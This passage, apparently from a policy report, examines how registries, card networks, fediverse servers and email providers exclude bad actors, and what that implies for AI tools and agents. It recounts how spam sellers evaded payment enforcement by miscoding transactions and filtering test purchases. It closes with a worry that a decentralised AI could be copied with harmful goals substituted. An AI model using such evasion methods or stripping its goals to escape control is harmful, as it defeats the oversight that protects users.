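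Neither study measures what share of custom GPTs broke OpenAI's rules. Both date from 2024, and OpenAI may have improved its enforcement since. But they show that central control of a store was not enough to remove violations that an outsider could find with a search or by reading what an Action requests. A malware scanner would not have found these violations, because a girlfriend chatbot, for example, contains no malicious code.

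### Tools written by AI

Reviewers also have to keep up with AI systems that help write the tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools on public MCP servers for the UK AI Security Institute. The share of new servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in about a year. Among all servers in the study, the share was 28%. Most of the servers with these signs came from developers who had used Claude Code.

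Signs of AI assistance don't show that a tool is bad or that no human checked it, and developers may use AI without leaving any such signs. AI assistance makes tools easier to produce, which affects exclusion as well as review. If a registry bans the programmer's service, the programmer has to build something that looks new and list it under a new account. When an AI can do the building in an afternoon, getting the new account is the main obstacle left.

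AI also makes reviewing cheaper. The language model was the most sensitive of ClawHub's three scanners, and Anthropic uses Claude to scan customers' uploads. Whether reviewers can keep up depends partly on who pays for these checks. Attackers pay for their tools because they expect to profit, but a free registry earns nothing from scanning a skill more thoroughly.

The tools are also becoming more powerful. Stein estimated usage from downloads and found that tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of usage in 16 months. Most supported medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions grew quickly.

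Stein tracked these financial tools as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. So public registries can help regulators notice a new risk early, even if the operators remove nothing. But downloads don't show whether an agent ever used a tool, and many companies keep their tools private. A regulator who found a dangerous payment tool through a registry would still need someone able to stop the payments.

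## Payment networks: rules passed down through banks

Card networks can stop payments to sellers they have never dealt with. Visa and Mastercard have no contract with most of the shops that take their cards. They make rules for banks, and the banks impose those rules on the payment firms and shops they serve.

Five parties take part when the shopper pays for her washing machine by card: the shopper, the retailer, a bank for each, and the card network. The shopper's bank, called the issuing bank, gave her the card. The retailer's bank, called the acquiring bank, collects card payments for the retailer. The network carries the acquiring bank's request to the issuing bank, which approves or declines it. If it approves, the money follows about a day later. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes other companies that often stand between the retailer and its bank, including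 processors that handle the technical work and firms that sign up many small sellers under one account.

### How a rule reaches the seller

Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 has mattered more than any other in disputes over values. The June 2025 version bans any transaction that is illegal or that may damage Mastercard's goodwill "in the sole discretion of the Corporation" (Mastercard, 2025). Its examples include images of non-consensual sex that lack serious artistic value, and any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable.

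The penalty falls on the acquiring bank. Mastercard can charge it $200,000 for each offending merchant, or $2,500 a day if the bank can prove that the breach began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it. Mastercard can also make the bank pay for an outside audit. According to LegitScript, a company that monitors merchants for banks, the acquiring bank can pass a fine down to the merchant.

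Mastercard can also put the merchant on MATCH, a list of sellers that banks consult before they open an account. LegitScript says the list covers accounts closed in the previous five years. GoDaddy, which offers payment services to small businesses, says its banks' restrictions generally prevent it from accepting companies on the list, though it suggests that processors specialising in riskier businesses might accept them. A seller can therefore lose access to several payment firms because of a decision by one.

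Visa's system is similar. According to Visa, an acquiring bank must register merchants in high-risk trades and certify every quarter that they comply with the law and Visa's requirements. G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program* lists fines of up to $100,000 a month for banks that take on such merchants without first registering for that kind of business. It includes dating services among the high-risk trades. These trades are legal, but Visa considers them risky without proper controls, according to Nuvei's *Visa Integrity Risk Program*.

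Visa also tracks each merchant's ratio of fraud reports and disputed payments to completed sales, which doesn't require anyone to inspect the seller. Since October 2025, a merchant with a ratio of 2.2% or more has had to pay $8 for each disputed online or phone sale, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*. This works for rules whose victims notice the breach, such as a rule against charging for goods that never arrive. It would not catch the freelance programmer who sells places in his ranking, because the shopper doesn't know anything is wrong.

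### Why banks refuse doubtful sellers

Suppose a seller takes $1 million a year in card payments and its bank keeps $5,000 of that after costs. A single $200,000 charge from Mastercard would wipe out 40 years of this income. If the bank couldn't recover the money from the seller, it would do better to refuse the account whenever it saw more than a 2.5% chance of a charge in a year, so it would refuse even a seller it was 95% sure would avoid one.

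Some banks accept more risk for a higher price. McCoy and colleagues report that card processing could cost an ordinary shop under 2% of its sales, while a firm serving high-risk sellers might charge 10% or more. If the bank in the example kept $60,000 a year, it could tolerate a 30% chance of the charge. Lawful sellers in sensitive trades can therefore often find a bank, but they pay more to cover the risk that somebody will judge them unlawful or distasteful.

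The chain makes refusals more common. If a seller needs a processor, a sales firm and a bank to agree, and each independently refuses 10% of lawful sellers in that trade, about 27% will fail at the first attempt. Nobody in the chain gains much from defending a small customer. Banks can reduce their risk without refusing sellers by using a monitoring company. LegitScript, which is one, says that banks that do this can have 75% to 100% of a fine waived. However, this gives another private company a say in which sellers look suspicious.

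### Tracing the money behind spam

The best evidence that payment is a powerful point of control comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) asked which of the services behind a spam campaign would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and visited a sample that covered nearly all the advertised sites. They grouped the shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales programmes, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission.

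To find the banks, the researchers tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 reached authorisation. Their card issuer's records showed which bank had requested each payment. Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. One bank, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, accounted for over 60%.

The 95% figure is a share of spam, not sales, and a programme that sent less spam than another might still have sold more. The researchers also assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the orders they placed.

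Banks were a good target because they were hard to replace, as well as because spammers relied on only a few of them. One Russian registrar had handled almost 40% of the advertised domain names, but a spammer could switch to another registrar and buy a new name for under a dollar, while arranging a new account to accept cards took days or weeks. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, they found that many programmes had changed banks but only one new bank had appeared.

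They suggested that American banks blacklist the banks that served spammers and refuse certain payments to them. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than the programmes could open new accounts. Nobody would have needed to persuade a bank in Azerbaijan, where selling the goods might not have been illegal.

### What happened after complaints

*Priceless* tests whether closing accounts works. McCoy and colleagues made 676 attempts to buy from 25 medicine programmes and 15 pirated-software programmes over about two years. Of these, 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. During that time, companies whose products the programmes were copying began to complain to the card networks, and the researchers obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. A complaint worked as follows:

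1. An investigator bought something from the shop by card.
2. The payment record identified the seller's account and acquiring bank.
3. The owner of the brand complained to the card network.
4. The network told the bank to act and threatened it with fines.
5. The bank closed the account and could keep money it had held back from the seller's earlier sales.

In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next orders after an account went out of use, with or without a complaint.

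| Next order from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly made programmes change banks. Overall, the share of closed accounts with no later sale was hardly higher after complaints than after closures for other reasons, but the two trades differed. For pirated software, no later order succeeded after the closure of 6 of 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of 44 without. For medicines, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so there is no sign that complaints stopped those sales.

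These numbers are small, and a failed order doesn't prove that a programme had closed, since the programme may have recognised the researchers. But other evidence suggests that the software programmes did close. One told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new processor, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had shut. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to persistent complaints, which covered every software programme and continued when a programme changed banks. The campaign against medicine sellers was less thorough.

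Even moving to another bank was expensive. Firms serving high-risk sellers commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a programme that lost its account could forfeit that money, in many cases more than $1 million. At 10% for 180 days, a seller taking $20,000 a month would have about $12,000 held back, which makes a card account much harder to abandon than a $200 name in a registry.

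The programmes adapted in several ways:

- They screened customers. Fourteen medicine programmes phoned buyers to confirm orders, and some asked for identity documents. This cost them real customers, and one spammer said that only about 10% of his orders were going through.
- They stopped selling the complainant's products. Two software programmes removed one company's programs and kept selling pirated copies of everyone else's. Only the owner of a brand could complain about it, so their banks kept the accounts open.
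- They disguised what they sold. Each card payment carries a code for the seller's type of business. In 2010 nearly 90% of the medicine payments had the right code. After Visa tightened its rules for pharmacies, the share with a wrong code rose to almost 70%. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

Efforts to evade detection continued after the study. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how processors for counterfeit shops built systems to filter out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. PYMNTS's *Ferreting Out Transaction Laundering* gives the example of an apparent food shop whose account took payments for an illegal drug. According to Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience*, scam shops still try to hide the link between their websites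 and the accounts that receive the money. All these tricks are meant to prevent detection, and a bank can still close an account once it knows whom it is really serving.

### Pornhub and the rules for adult sites

Counterfeiting and card fraud are already illegal, so a card network that acts against them is helping to enforce the law. Payment firms have also long refused some lawful business. In 2003, for example, PayPal announced that it would stop handling payments for legal adult content.

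In a December 2020 *New York Times* column, Nicholas Kristof described videos on Pornhub that showed rape and the sexual abuse of children, and urged card companies to act. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped payments to the site. Pornhub then removed every video from uploaders whose identity it hadn't verified, which was most of its more than 13 million videos. Some victims had spent years trying to get videos of themselves removed.

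Pornhub removed videos according to who had uploaded them rather than what they showed, so a great deal of lawful material disappeared too. Verified performers who sold their own videos through the site lost card payments even though they had complied with the new policy. The site survived on advertising and took cryptocurrency for subscriptions. In August 2022, soon after an American judge let a victim's lawsuit against Visa go ahead, the two networks also suspended payments to the site's advertising business.

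Mastercard turned its concerns into a general standard in 2021. From that October, banks had to confirm that adult sites checked the age and identity of everyone who uploaded or appeared in a video, reviewed content before publication and resolved complaints within seven working days. This rule is much better than "nothing that damages the brand", because a site can tell in advance whether it complies and a bank can ask for the records.

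Even so, Mastercard's new rules added to the cost of serving a lawful trade. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that the rules harmed lawful sex workers. The rules set a clear standard, but this didn't stop banks from being more cautious than it required. When OnlyFans, a subscription site where many performers sell sexual content, announced a ban on explicit material in August 2021, its founder blamed banks that had refused its business, not Mastercard's rules. The company dropped the plan within a week.

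### Steam, itch.io and Civitai

In July 2025, the campaign group Collective Shout demanded that payment companies stop doing business with Steam, the largest online store for PC games. It objected to games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Bounding Into Comics' *Valve Fires Back After Mastercard Denies Role In Steam Adult Content Purge* reports that the group made the demand in an open letter to the heads of six companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, and said it had already contacted the game stores without success.

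Steam's owner, Valve, then banned "certain kinds of adult content" and attributed the change to payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Itch.io, a store for independent developers, went further and hid more than 20,000 titles with adult content, according to Notebookcheck. Some of the Steam games may have promoted illegal acts, but the stores also removed or hid games that seem to have only contained sex.

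In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restrictions, and said it allowed "all lawful purchases". Valve's reply, which appears in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), was that the pressure had come through payment processors and their banks. Valve said it told the processors that it tried to distribute only legal games, and that they rejected this standard, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

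Both accounts could be accurate. Mastercard didn't need to review any games itself, because the processors applied its rule and had good reason to apply it broadly. But the claim that Mastercard allows all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with the rule, which lets the company refuse lawful material it finds offensive.

Itch.io soon began listing free adult games again. The network's power didn't extend to these games because they didn't need a payment processor. Paid games had to wait until the store found a payment firm that would accept them.

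Civitai, a marketplace for AI models that generate images, had a similar dispute in May 2025. Its card processor stopped serving it because the site would not remove explicit AI-generated content. Civitai kept most of that content and turned to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. The same month, it banned all models made to imitate real people, citing payment companies' requirements and new laws.

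The ban removed many models that people used to make fake sexual images of others without their consent. Because it applied to every real person, it also covered models for harmless pictures and satire. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, where anyone could download them for free. Payment pressure changed one marketplace's rules, but the models stayed available elsewhere because they cost almost nothing to copy.

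### Who should make the rules

The main argument for using payment networks is that they work where public authorities are slow or lack jurisdiction. A woman whose abuser uploads a video to a foreign site might need a court in another country to get it removed. Visa and Mastercard got Pornhub to change its policy worldwide in days. Supporters can add that nobody should force private companies like these to profit from images of rape.

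The argument against enforcement by Visa and Mastercard is that their refusal is much harder to get around than an ordinary company's. Levchenko and colleagues noted that only these two networks reached most of the Western customers whom spammers wanted. This lack of alternatives makes the networks effective against counterfeiters, but it also leaves a lawful seller they refuse with almost nowhere else to go. The networks are also unelected, and campaigners who fail to persuade a legislature can try to persuade them instead.

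Sellers also have little chance to object. In an older edition of its rules, Mastercard (2022) reserved the sole right to interpret and enforce them. Its customers, mainly banks, could ask a Mastercard executive to review a penalty, for a possible fee of $500, and the result was final. Merchants who had lost their accounts could not use this procedure. A developer whose game disappeared from Steam had even less access, because Valve, a processor and a bank stood between her and the company whose rule they cited.

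American policy has turned against some of these refusals, which critics call "debanking". An August 2025 executive order on "fair banking" directed federal regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason for it to drop customers, and to look for banks that had denied services because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. The order does not address the Steam case well, because it mainly concerns what regulators ask of banks, while Rule 5.12.7 is a private contract that protects Mastercard's own reputation. A bank could follow the new guidance and still face a $200,000 charge from Mastercard.

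The follow-up has addressed the networks more directly. In March 2026 the FTC sent letters warning PayPal, Mastercard and other companies against blocking access to goods and services (Beckers, 2026, *Directeur FTC keurt blokkade voor de aanschaf van bepaalde games af*). The letters don't change the rule, however. Britain's payments regulator has concentrated on what the networks charge. *Visa And Mastercard Face New Reporting Rules From UK Payment Systems Regulator* (Faridi, 2026) describes new financial reporting duties that followed a long investigation of fees.

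In Poland, the government decides which gambling sites to block, and the mobile payment system BLIK enforces the decision. BLIK checks every transaction against the Finance Ministry's register of illegal gambling sites and declines any match, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Poland Wired a Payment Scheme to a Blocklist. Brazil Deputised the Banks*. Brazil uses its banks for the same purpose. With a public list, a seller can at least find out who made the decision and under which law, and a processor has no reason to guess what might embarrass a card company.

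A casino can move to a new domain name faster than a ministry can list it, and a government could put its critics on the register. This approach also works only within one country, so it lacks some of the global reach that made the card networks attractive.

### What a payment network can see when an agent pays

Several companies have adapted these systems to agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce both give an approved agent a substitute card number that the network can limit or cancel without replacing the shopper's card. Visa also has a format for agents to sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell them from unknown bots. PayPal's terms for a new type of payment by agents took effect in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

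A different design, x402, doesn't use cards, so the seller doesn't need an account with an acquiring bank. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402 in 2025 for small payments between programs. When an agent requests something from a service, the service replies with a price and an address for the money. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar), and repeats the request. The service or a company acting for it checks the payment and records it on a blockchain, and the service returns the result.

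| Payment scheme | What others can see | Who can refuse or block the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Which approved agent is paying, whom and how much | Mastercard, either bank, the shop |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The same, plus the agent's signature on requests to the shop | Visa, either bank, the shop |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | A signed record of what the shopper allowed | The shop, the payment processor, the issuer of the card |
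| x402 with a stablecoin | The two addresses and the amount | The seller, a company that checks payments for it, the issuer of the stablecoin |

The card schemes and AP2 are useful against an agent that spends money without permission. If an agent's purchases led to unusually many disputes, a network could cancel the agent's approval, and its maker would lose access to every shop that requires that approval. Card networks could become gatekeepers for agents, as they already are for sellers, with the same advantages and the same problems of legitimacy.

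None of the schemes shows why the agent chose a particular washing machine. If the retailer paid the programmer's comparison service to rank it first, the shopper's card payment looks the same as it would after an honest recommendation. If the shopper finds out and disputes the charge, Visa counts the dispute against the retailer in its ratio, not against the comparison service. A network could ban undisclosed payments for ranking and make banks apply the rule to any comparison service that takes cards. But a test purchase only traces the customer's money, so it wouldn't show what the retailer paid for its ranking.

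The closest equivalent to a card network for stablecoins is the company that issues the token. Circle, the issuer of the widely used USDC, can freeze the tokens at a particular address, and did so in August 2022 after the US government imposed sanctions on the service Tornado Cash. A freeze can deprive the owner of the money at that address, but it does little to stop them from returning, since a new address is free and requires no approval. Exchanges that convert tokens into ordinary money usually check customers' identity, but a seller who pays its own bills in stablecoins may seldom need an exchange.

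When the counterfeit programmes lost their card accounts around 2012, they tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that this failed. Few shoppers then had any bitcoin or wanted to learn how to use it. An agent removes much of that obstacle because it can pay in whatever form the seller accepts, and its owner only has to approve the price. The old result is therefore weak evidence that sellers excluded from card networks will struggle when agents do the buying.

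### When there is no sale to refuse

A payment network can indirectly affect some free tools and skills, because their makers still need income. Most visitors used Pornhub without paying, but the suspension of its advertising payments still affected the site. Similarly, if the programmer's service is free to shoppers and funded by retailers, a bank that handled the retailers' payments could close his account.

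Payment rules don't work against password thieves, or against a hobbyist who gives away a model for making fake nudes. To stop them, someone has to take the skill or model offline, or persuade other services not to connect to it.

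## Federated platforms: each server decides whom to block

Refusing to connect is the main sanction in the fediverse, a federation (network) of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Many servers run Mastodon, free software that resembles Twitter, and others run alternatives such as Pleroma. Mastodon has roughly 735,000 monthly active users, according to The Next Web's *Mastodon adds email newsletters*. Nobody owns the whole fediverse, so it resembles an open marketplace of AI services more than an app store or a card network does.

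### How servers exchange posts and cut each other off

Suppose Ana has an account on a server for gardeners and follows Ben, whose account is on a server for cyclists. When Ben writes a post, his server sends a copy to Ana's server in a published format called ActivityPub. Her server stores it and shows it to her. Ben's account name includes his server's domain name, so Ana's server can identify where the post came from.

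If Ben starts insulting gardeners, Ana's administrator can remove his posts from her own server. She can't delete his account or the originals. She can complain to Ben's administrator, who may ignore her. If many of the cyclists misbehave, she can act against their whole server, and Mastodon's documentation describes three levels of severity:

1. **Reject media.** Her server stops processing pictures and other files from the cyclists' server but still accepts text.
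2. **Limit.** Her server hides the cyclists from everyone who doesn't already follow them. A cyclist who wants to follow a gardener has to ask.
3. **Suspend.** Her server stops storing the cyclists' posts and deletes every follow between the two servers. Those follows don't come back if she changes her mind.

People in the fediverse call the last step defederation. Pleroma also lets administrators filter posts by their content, for example by rejecting any post that mentions too many people at once.

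The cyclists' server keeps running even if other servers block it. Its members can still talk to each other and to people on any server that hasn't suspended theirs. By default, they can also read the gardeners' public posts, unless Ana's administrator changes a setting. A block mainly protects the members of the server that imposes it, and the only penalty for the blocked server is a smaller audience.

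### Gab

Gab is a social network that attracted many far-right users. Google banned its app in August 2017 for hate speech, according to Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*, and Apple had also kept the app out of its store. In July 2019 Gab replaced its own software with Mastodon's, so its members could reach it through any Mastodon app. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, considered this a way around the two companies' bans.

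Mastodon's creator, Eugen Rochko, could not stop the social network Gab from using Mastodon's code in 2019, because the licence lets anyone use the software for any purpose if they keep the same licence and publish their changes (Rochko, *Gab switches to Mastodon's code*, 2019). One user asked for a ban on Gab in Mastodon's own code, but Rochko left the decision to each server. Many servers blocked Gab, including mastodon.social, which Rochko's organisation runs. The organisation also stopped promoting servers that would not commit to opposing racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. Two weeks into the dispute, Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) called the federated model "somewhat resilient so far."

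Servers that blocked Gab kept its posts from their users without needing a central authority. But Gab continued to serve its own members, and it was still running a modified version of Mastodon in October 2021. That month, Mastodon's lawyers sent Gab a cease-and-desist letter because it hadn't published its current code for seven months. Gab updated the published code the same day. The only rule Mastodon's makers could enforce against Gab was about sharing software, and Gab could comply without removing any racist posts.

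### What a block does to each side

*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) studied 214 blocks from 2021 and 2022. It compared each account that had talked to someone on the other server before the block with a similar account that no block had affected. On the blocked servers, an account with typical activity fell from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, or about 21%. Its posts didn't become measurably less toxic, according to software that scores how rude a comment is. This isn't surprising, since Mastodon doesn't tell members of a blocked server that another server has blocked it, or why.

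Accounts on the blocking servers showed no clear drop in activity. If blocking does so little harm to the servers that do it, administrators have less reason to leave the punishment to others. However, this comparison included only 150 accounts on the blocking side, and its results are consistent with anything from a 22% fall in activity to a 7% rise. It also excluded accounts affected by blocks on more than one day, so the findings may not apply to servers like Gab that many others block.

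Most blocked servers lose only a small part of the network. In *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021) collected the policies of 1,298 Pleroma servers. These servers had blocked 1,200 others, on Pleroma and elsewhere, but 87% of the blocked servers had each been blocked by fewer than ten servers. More servers blocked Gab than any other.

Blocks also affect many people who have done nothing wrong. Hassan and colleagues rated the public posts of about 1,620 users on blocked Pleroma servers and classed 95.8% of users as harmless. That figure is probably too high. A user counted as harmful only if their posts averaged at least 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity, profanity or sexual content, so someone who sent one threat among a hundred ordinary messages would count as harmless. The software also rated only text. With a threshold of 0.5, 86.4% of users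 still counted as harmless.

Administrators can be slow to act. *Will Admins Cope?* (Anaobi, Raman and colleagues, 2023) found that Pleroma servers took an average of 82 days from first contact with another server to their first policy against it. For the ten servers with the most policies against them, the average was about 60 days. These delays include any time before the other server misbehaved, so they overstate how long administrators took to respond. But 72% of the servers had only one administrator, and two thirds ran only the default policies. During the ten-month study, the number of posts grew by 60% and the number of administrators by 36%.

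Most Mastodon servers don't publish their blocklists, so it is harder to tell how many block others. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published a blocklist, and 169 of those gave reasons. Spam was the most common reason, followed by harassment and bots.

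Size protects a server from blocks. Two of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block mastodon.social because they thought it was badly moderated, but this would have cut their own members off from a huge number of people. A small server that blocks a large one loses far more contacts than the large one does. An AI company that dropped a very popular service would face a similar problem with its own customers.

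### Shared lists and who pays for them

An administrator who can't investigate thousands of servers can import a list that someone else maintains. One popular list, Seirdy's Tier-0, includes a server if it appears on at least 15 of 27 other blocklists. Its maintainer doesn't reveal which lists those are. A server listed by mistake can lose many connections at once without knowing who accused it. Some maintainers admit that they know English-language servers best. One moderator told Zhang and colleagues that hostile groups might use mass complaints to get marginalised people blocked, as already happens on centralised platforms.

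Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), an American charity, tried to provide such lists and other help to the whole network. Its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026) covers 184 servers and communities, which together host about 42% of known fediverse accounts. Of these servers and communities, 58% used blocklists, up from 50% a year earlier. There was one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 in the previous survey, though the change may partly reflect who answered. About one moderator in five reported trauma or burnout. The communities that shared their finances together raised $13,933 a month and had fixed costs of $21,402.

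IFTAS planned a budget of $1.2 million for 2025–26, but a year of appeals to hundreds of companies and charities had raised just under $10,000, according to its *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*. In March 2025, it closed several services (IFTAS, 2025), including FediCheck, a tool that applied its blocklists automatically. Four of Zhang and colleagues' twelve interviewees had used FediCheck. IFTAS closed its forum for moderators that October. By January 2026, it had one full-time worker, who was unpaid, although it still maintained two blocklists. Every server benefits from a good public list whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the funding to others.

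Public funding has since addressed part of this problem. Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026) announced a €614,000 contract with a German public fund, partly to let servers subscribe to shared blocklists. Administrators will be able to apply a list automatically or review each entry first. Paul's *Mastodon 5.0 launches with a redesigned composer, better navigation, and quick actions* (2026) reported that the feature arrived as an experiment in Mastodon 5.0 on 2 December 2026. According to Releasebot's *Mastodon Release Notes* (2026), the developers expect to enable it for all servers in the next release.

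IFTAS now argues for reversing the default, so that a new server can't exchange posts with others until they approve it. Fedi.Tips' *Importing ready-made server blocklists on your own Mastodon server* explains Mastodon's existing option for this, "Limited Federation Mode". An approval list stops a hostile server from returning under a new domain name, which a blocklist can't do. But a well-meaning new server also starts with no contacts, and its operator has to persuade the operator of each other server to approve it. If every server used an approval list, the network would still have no single owner, but it would no longer be open to unknown servers.

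### Victims on neither server

A server's block works best when the victim is on that server. It does little for a child in an abuse image that strangers exchange on other servers.

For *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), David Thiel and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory scanned about 325,000 posts from 25 of the most popular Mastodon servers over two days. They compared the images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material and found 112 matches, the first within about five minutes. The method detects only images that investigators have already catalogued, so it would have missed new ones. A server that blocks another server hosting such images stops receiving them, but only the other server's administrator, its hosting company or the police can take them down.

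Large platforms routinely check uploads against these fingerprints, but few volunteers can afford to. IFTAS built a shared detection service for them but closed it, along with other services, in March 2025. The technology had cost more than $60,000 a year, not counting legal advice and human review. Mastodon plans to offer an opt-in replacement by mid-2027, four years after the Stanford study, but administrators who tolerate the images can choose not to use it.

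### Labels instead of blocks

Bluesky, a social network with 44.8 million registered users, has a less drastic method than blocking servers. Since March 2024, anyone has been able to run a service that attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. Users choose which labelling services to follow, and whether each label should hide a post, add a warning or have no effect. A label can apply to a single account, so it avoids much of the harm that server blocks do to innocent people. Users who disagree about what counts as rude can also follow different services.

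The same idea could work for AI services. A consumer group might label the freelance programmer's comparison service "takes money from retailers", and the maker of a shopping agent could decide whether to avoid services with that label. Somebody would still have to discover the payments and fund the work. IFTAS ran a labelling service for Bluesky but closed it along with FediCheck.

Bluesky enforces its most serious rules directly rather than through optional labels. The company runs the main app and its own moderation service, which users of that app can't switch off, and it removes illegal material from its own servers. Independent labellers mostly add to its decisions.

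Blocklists can also be used across networks. New Social's *Launch* describes a feature that lets people on Bluesky's network use fediverse blocklists, including those of IFTAS. A shared list of harmful AI services could similarly cover several registries if they all identified each service in the same way.

### Email and its largest providers

Email was federated long before social media was. Anyone can run a mail server, and every other server decides whether to accept its messages. Since the late 1990s, organisations such as Spamhaus have published lists of the numeric addresses of machines that send spam. A receiving server can look up the sending machine's address and refuse the message if the address is listed. These organisations resemble the medieval judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, who keeps a record while each trader decides whom to refuse.

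A blocklist is less useful if a spammer can pretend to be someone else. Engineers developed three standards to prevent this:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check against a key the domain has published.
- DMARC checks that the domain the reader sees matches one that passed either test, and lets its owner say what receivers should do with mail that fails.

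These make it possible to hold a domain responsible for the mail it sends, but they don't show that a message is honest, since a spammer can sign mail from his own domain.

All three standards existed by 2012, but many senders didn't use them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring them of bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Bulk senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025.

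Email offers only partial support for decentralised enforcement. Independent servers voluntarily used blocklists for decades, which reduced the spam that reached their users. But adoption of the authentication standards remained patchy until companies with a very large share of the world's inboxes required them for delivery. A small provider with the same requirement would mainly have stopped its own customers from receiving mail. Bulk senders complied because they needed to reach Gmail's users, much as shops need to serve Visa cardholders.

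Even these gatekeepers haven't stopped people from sending spam. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 47% of the world's email in 2024. Email remains usable because filters keep most spam out of people's inboxes, and this kind of filtering is enough for a norm that still works when people often break it.

The concentration also hurts honest senders. In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up a mail server he had run for 23 years, because large providers kept rejecting his messages or hiding them as spam. Anyone may still run a mail server, but a few companies decide whether most people see its messages. IFTAS sees a similar risk for the fediverse, where volunteers may come to depend on a few corporate moderation services because they can't handle the volume themselves.

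### What blocking would need among AI services

To block a service, others must be able to recognise it when they encounter it again, see enough of its conduct to judge it, and tell one another what they found. This is fairly easy with fediverse servers and bulk email senders, but the difficulty varies among AI services.

| Who would be blocked | Lasting address | Conduct that others can see | Shared blocklists |
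|---|---|---|---|
| Fediverse server | Domain name, which is part of every member's account name | Public posts | Several |
| Bulk email sender | Domain name and numeric address | Messages, which recipients can report | Several, some from the 1990s |
| AI tool on its maker's server | Web address, which is cheap to replace | Answers, which each user sees only for their own requests | Registries keep separate records of removals |
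| Skill | None once someone has copied the files | Its text, though its effects occur on the user's machine | Scan results in some registries |
| Agent that contacts other agents | Often none that others can verify | Its messages, which each counterparty sees only for its own deals | None in wide use |

A fediverse server that changes its domain name to escape a block loses its members' followers. An AI tool may lose very little by changing its address, because agents can find it again through a registry. Blocking by IP address is even less reliable. Mastodon warns its administrators that different people may share an IP address. Many AI services run on the same few cloud companies' machines, so an agent maker that blocked one tool's IP address might cut off many unrelated services.

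Detecting misconduct is a harder problem, because anyone can read a server's public posts but a shopper sees only one ranking from the comparison service. The company behind a popular shopping agent might see thousands of rankings and notice that one retailer comes first more often than its prices justify. That company could also do the programmer the most damage by refusing to use his service. So the most effective blocks would probably come from a handful of large agent makers. They could require AI services to prove who runs them, as Google and Yahoo required of bulk email senders, and small agent makers would benefit too. But the large companies would then control access to their users, and a freelance programmer could have as much trouble reaching those users as Fenollosa had reaching Gmail's.

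A company can protect its own customers by blocking a tool that returns spam or bad advice, and it doesn't need anyone's permission. But it can't stop someone else's agent from using the same tool to get help with a weapon.

### Copying the software and leaving

Gab also shows that even a perfect blocklist would not stop people who reject a network's rules from forking it, which means copying its software to start another network. The formats that connect AI services are open too, so the makers of banned services could set up their own registry and keep using MCP.

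How much they lose depends on what they need from the people they leave behind. The comparison service needs shoppers and retailers, so it would earn little in a registry that no popular agent searched, while a model that makes fake nudes needs only someone to download it.

Ben Goertzel, who leads the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, wants to build a very capable AI that runs across many people's machines. He worries about a more serious kind of copying, in which someone could copy part of this AI, remove its beneficial goals and add harmful ones. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes making the dangerous part impossible to take elsewhere.

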